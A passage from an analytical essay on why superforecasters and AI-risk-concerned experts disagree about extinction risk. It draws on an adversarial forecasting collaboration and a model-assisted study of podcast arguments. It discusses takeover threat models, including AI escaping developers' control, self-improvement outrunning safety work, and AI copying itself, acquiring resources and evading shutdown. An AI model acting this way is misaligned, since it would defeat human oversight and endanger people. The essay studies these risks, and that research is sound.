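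| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | None |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2.0% wider |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 5.3% wider |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 10.3% wider |

Learning the answer to any one of the questions closest to takeoff speed, which are about AI that writes AI and sudden gains in efficiency, would remove less than 2 percent of the disagreement. The robotics question, which is about the gap between thinking and building, would remove slightly more. None of the high-scoring questions is about whether one company or country could overpower the rest.

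The assumptions could still matter despite the low scores. The answers known in 2030 may be weak evidence about 2100. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent also can't consistently expect to raise it much, because if they saw more than a 10 percent chance of ending up above 1 percent, their estimate should already be higher. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. They also considered each event separately, so the scores don't measure how they would react to several surprises together.

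The question about economic growth gives a better reason for doubt. Growth of more than 15 percent a year would be a sign of takeoff in Christiano's sense. Ten participants thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four thought it would make no difference. Within the concerned group, six expected lower risk and five expected higher. Some participants reasoned that such growth would mean people had learned to control very capable AI, and others that it would mean dangerous AI was on its way. People who disagree about whether an assumption raises or lowers the risk won't reach similar estimates just by agreeing on the assumption.

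### What the groups expected after 2030

Rosenberg and colleagues found more of the disagreement in longer-term expectations. They name four:

- how long AI will take to get far beyond people in every relevant field
- how often AI will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

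The first of these combines takeoff speed with the arrival date of human-level AI. The second is about alignment, and the third is largely about the physical gap. The fourth is close to *U*, the chance that nobody corrects a misaligned AI in time.

Both groups gave a chance of about 90 percent that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that a few important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent.

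This 405-year gap is the best evidence that two of the three assumptions matter. The groups mostly agree that AI will match human thinking this century, but disagree about how long AI will then take to gain power over the physical world.

The disagreement also depends on how complete a disaster has to be:

| Outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
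| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| At least one of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| At least one of the same set within about a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The wider set adds the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues stress that the groups nearly agree over a thousand years, but most of the narrowing comes from adding these less complete disasters, which cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from 167 to 4.6. The extra nine centuries then cut it to 1.3. The sceptics seem to doubt mainly that a disaster this century would be total. However, the groups may have different disasters in mind. In a separate answer, the median sceptic gave a 4 percent chance that human misuse of AI, which isn't a takeover, would severely reduce well-being by 2100.

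### How the forecasts have fared

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, so few forecasts can be checked yet. All the sceptics came from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament. In that tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

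The question about evaluators is still undecided. The Hugging Face attack makes the sceptics' 1 percent look too low, but the question requires evaluators to conclude that AI can do three specific things outside a laboratory, and one attack during a test doesn't show that it can do all three.

The concerned group may have been too confident about regulation. Its median member gave an 80 percent chance that the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the median sceptic gave 10 percent. In October 2026 the United States still had no general requirement of this kind. If it still has none by 2030, the concerned group will have more reason to worry than its forecast implied.

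The sceptics gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure. They also expected AI to reach human-level thinking this century, so rapid progress on software benchmarks doesn't refute their low estimates of takeover risk. Progress in robotics, or AI that repeatedly escaped its developers' control, would be stronger evidence against those estimates.

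### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse Lex Fridman Podcast interviews from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast often features AI researchers and technology executives, and the guests studied had not agreed to take part in a debate.

The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these by type. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that contradicted each other. A disagreement counts as a root if settling another disagreement between the speakers wouldn't resolve it.

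| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Forecasts cause far more disagreement than their share of the premises would suggest, while current facts come up often but are relatively rarely disputed. This fits the idea that assumptions about the future divide people, but sorting premises by type can't show which assumptions do. "Takeoff will be gradual" is a forecast, and "rival AIs will stop a dangerous one" is a causal claim, but so is "training will give AI the wrong goals", which isn't about takeoff speed, decisive advantage or the gap between thinking and building.

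One pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, shows how the assumptions can matter. LeCun thinks AI risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models traced the pair's disagreement to three roots. The first is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of the pair's other disagreements follow from it. The second is whether good AIs could defeat rogue ones, which is part of the question of decisive advantage. The third is whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about a risk that allows no second chance.

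Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the causal reasoning on each side, counting 56 chains about how quickly decisive capability could emerge and 64 about whether developers can engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it. The most common story, with 14 chains, is that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. On speed, self-improving AI escapes control in ten pessimistic chains, and rapid progress outruns safety work in nine. The most common optimistic reply, with ten chains, is that superintelligence isn't near, a claim about when takeoff starts rather than how long it lasts.

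Decisive advantage appears less often. The claim that rivalry or competition will stop any one AI from dominating appears in four optimistic chains, and the claim that humans couldn't contest a far more intelligent AI appears in six pessimistic ones. Arguments from physical limits are also uncommon. Only two chains include the argument that physical and infrastructure limits prevent a fast takeover. At least three more rely on physical limits in other ways, such as AI's need for human infrastructure or the practical expertise needed to build a bioweapon.

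In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the difficulty of killing everyone was one of the sceptics' main arguments. Superforecasters estimating the chance of extinction may ask how it would physically happen, while computer scientists in an interview may talk more about what they build. Which assumption looks important therefore depends partly on whom researchers ask and what they ask about.

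The podcast study has other limits. One interviewer chose the guests and the questions, and some of the arguments predate today's AI by years. The models identified 12,761 root disagreements, but these come from pairing only 193 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions in thousands of ways. About three quarters of all the conclusions in the study also rested on at least one unstated premise that the models inferred.

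Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation. This is evidence that the models extracted the arguments accurately, but the students compared the chains with the models' own summaries, not with the interviews. They also didn't check whether the models had correctly classified disagreements as roots, so the percentages in the table are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

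### Alignment and timing as rival explanations

Beliefs about alignment explain a lot of the disagreement. The median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall to 2 percent if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12 percent, 600 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.02 percent. Several sceptics doubted that AI would want to harm people at all, as did the low-end reviewer of Carlsmith's report.

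However, a solution to alignment wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate. If the sceptics had relied on alignment being easy, news that it was solved should have lowered their estimate at least a little. They may have been thinking of human misuse, or they may not have trusted the experts, whom the concerned side would choose. They cared more about whether technology able to cause extinction was coming. The median sceptic would go to 0.75 percent if superforecasters became confident that it was, and to 0.19 percent if they didn't. The median concerned participant would stay at 25 percent either way. A study that settled one group's main question might therefore do nothing to persuade the other.

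The groups gave almost the same chance of human-level thinking by 2100, so whether it arrives this century can't explain a 167-fold difference. The exact date still could, because AI that reached human level in 2040 would have 60 years to become dangerous before 2100, while AI that reached it in 2090 would have ten. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different for later centuries. The start date also matters more to anyone who expects a long takeoff, so timing and takeoff speed are hard to separate.

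### The burden of proof

The two groups also started from different ideas of what is normal. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence for rapid extinction. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals, which would make human survival the outcome that needs explaining.

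People who start with different estimates can still disagree after seeing the same evidence, even if they respond to it in the same way. Suppose two people see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent should move to about 1 percent, and someone who starts at 20 percent should move to about 71 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

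Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project discussed which side has the burden of proof. One listed things that have never existed, such as superhuman AI, technology that could kill everyone, and supply chains that run without people. A sceptic can point to this record, while a concerned person has to explain why the future will be different, which could be why the concerned group relied more on long theoretical arguments. Another reader agreed but thought this was still a problem for the concerned group, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

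Both readers have a point, but the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because every item on the list would also be absent shortly before someone built the first dangerous AI. The record shows that such technology is hard to build, which most people already accept. We can learn much less from it about what would happen once someone had built it.

The podcast study can't measure how much the burden of proof matters. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof and that nobody can test predictions of AI catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. They reviewed a few disagreements that didn't fit their scheme and classified the ones about what counts as good evidence as disagreements about values.

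### Whether people choose assumptions to fit a conclusion

People who already feel that AI is dangerous may find fast takeoff convincing for that reason, and people who find the subject far-fetched may readily accept that laboratory work is slow. If so, the two groups would differ on the three assumptions, but those differences would not cause their disagreement about risk.

Some of the evidence fits this suspicion. In both groups, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether their peers would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference if those researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't determine whether people treat their peers' views as a sign of new information or simply conform, but they think the first is more likely.

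The reader who distrusted long arguments was also more suspicious of the concerned side because, if its members are right, they are among the most important people in history. The reader thought a superforecaster, by contrast, would lose little by moving to 2 or 3 percent. Superforecasters may have little money or fame at stake, but they also have a reputation for not getting carried away, which a higher estimate could damage. Neither side's motives show that its argument is wrong.

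Keeping the same estimate without one of these assumptions doesn't prove bias either. Yudkowsky and Soares say their case doesn't need runaway self-improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their own case. Either pair could be protecting a conclusion, or their argument may never have relied on the point in question. The split over economic growth suggests that at least some participants were thinking for themselves, since members of the same group drew opposite conclusions from the same event.

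A better test would give people the other side's assumptions and ask for a new estimate. Suppose a sceptic had to assume a one-year takeoff, an attainable decisive advantage and a small gap between thinking and building. If the sceptic's estimate were still 0.1 percent, none of the three assumptions could explain why it was low. If it rose to 10 percent, they would explain most of the reason. The same test would work on a concerned person who had to assume the opposite. The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests checking whether concerned people trust long theoretical arguments on subjects in which they have no stake.

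Participants recorded how particular events would change their estimates, which makes one test possible. The median sceptic said their estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If evaluators report such a finding by 2030, researchers can ask the same sceptics again and see whether they raise their estimates or give a new reason for keeping them at 0.1 percent.
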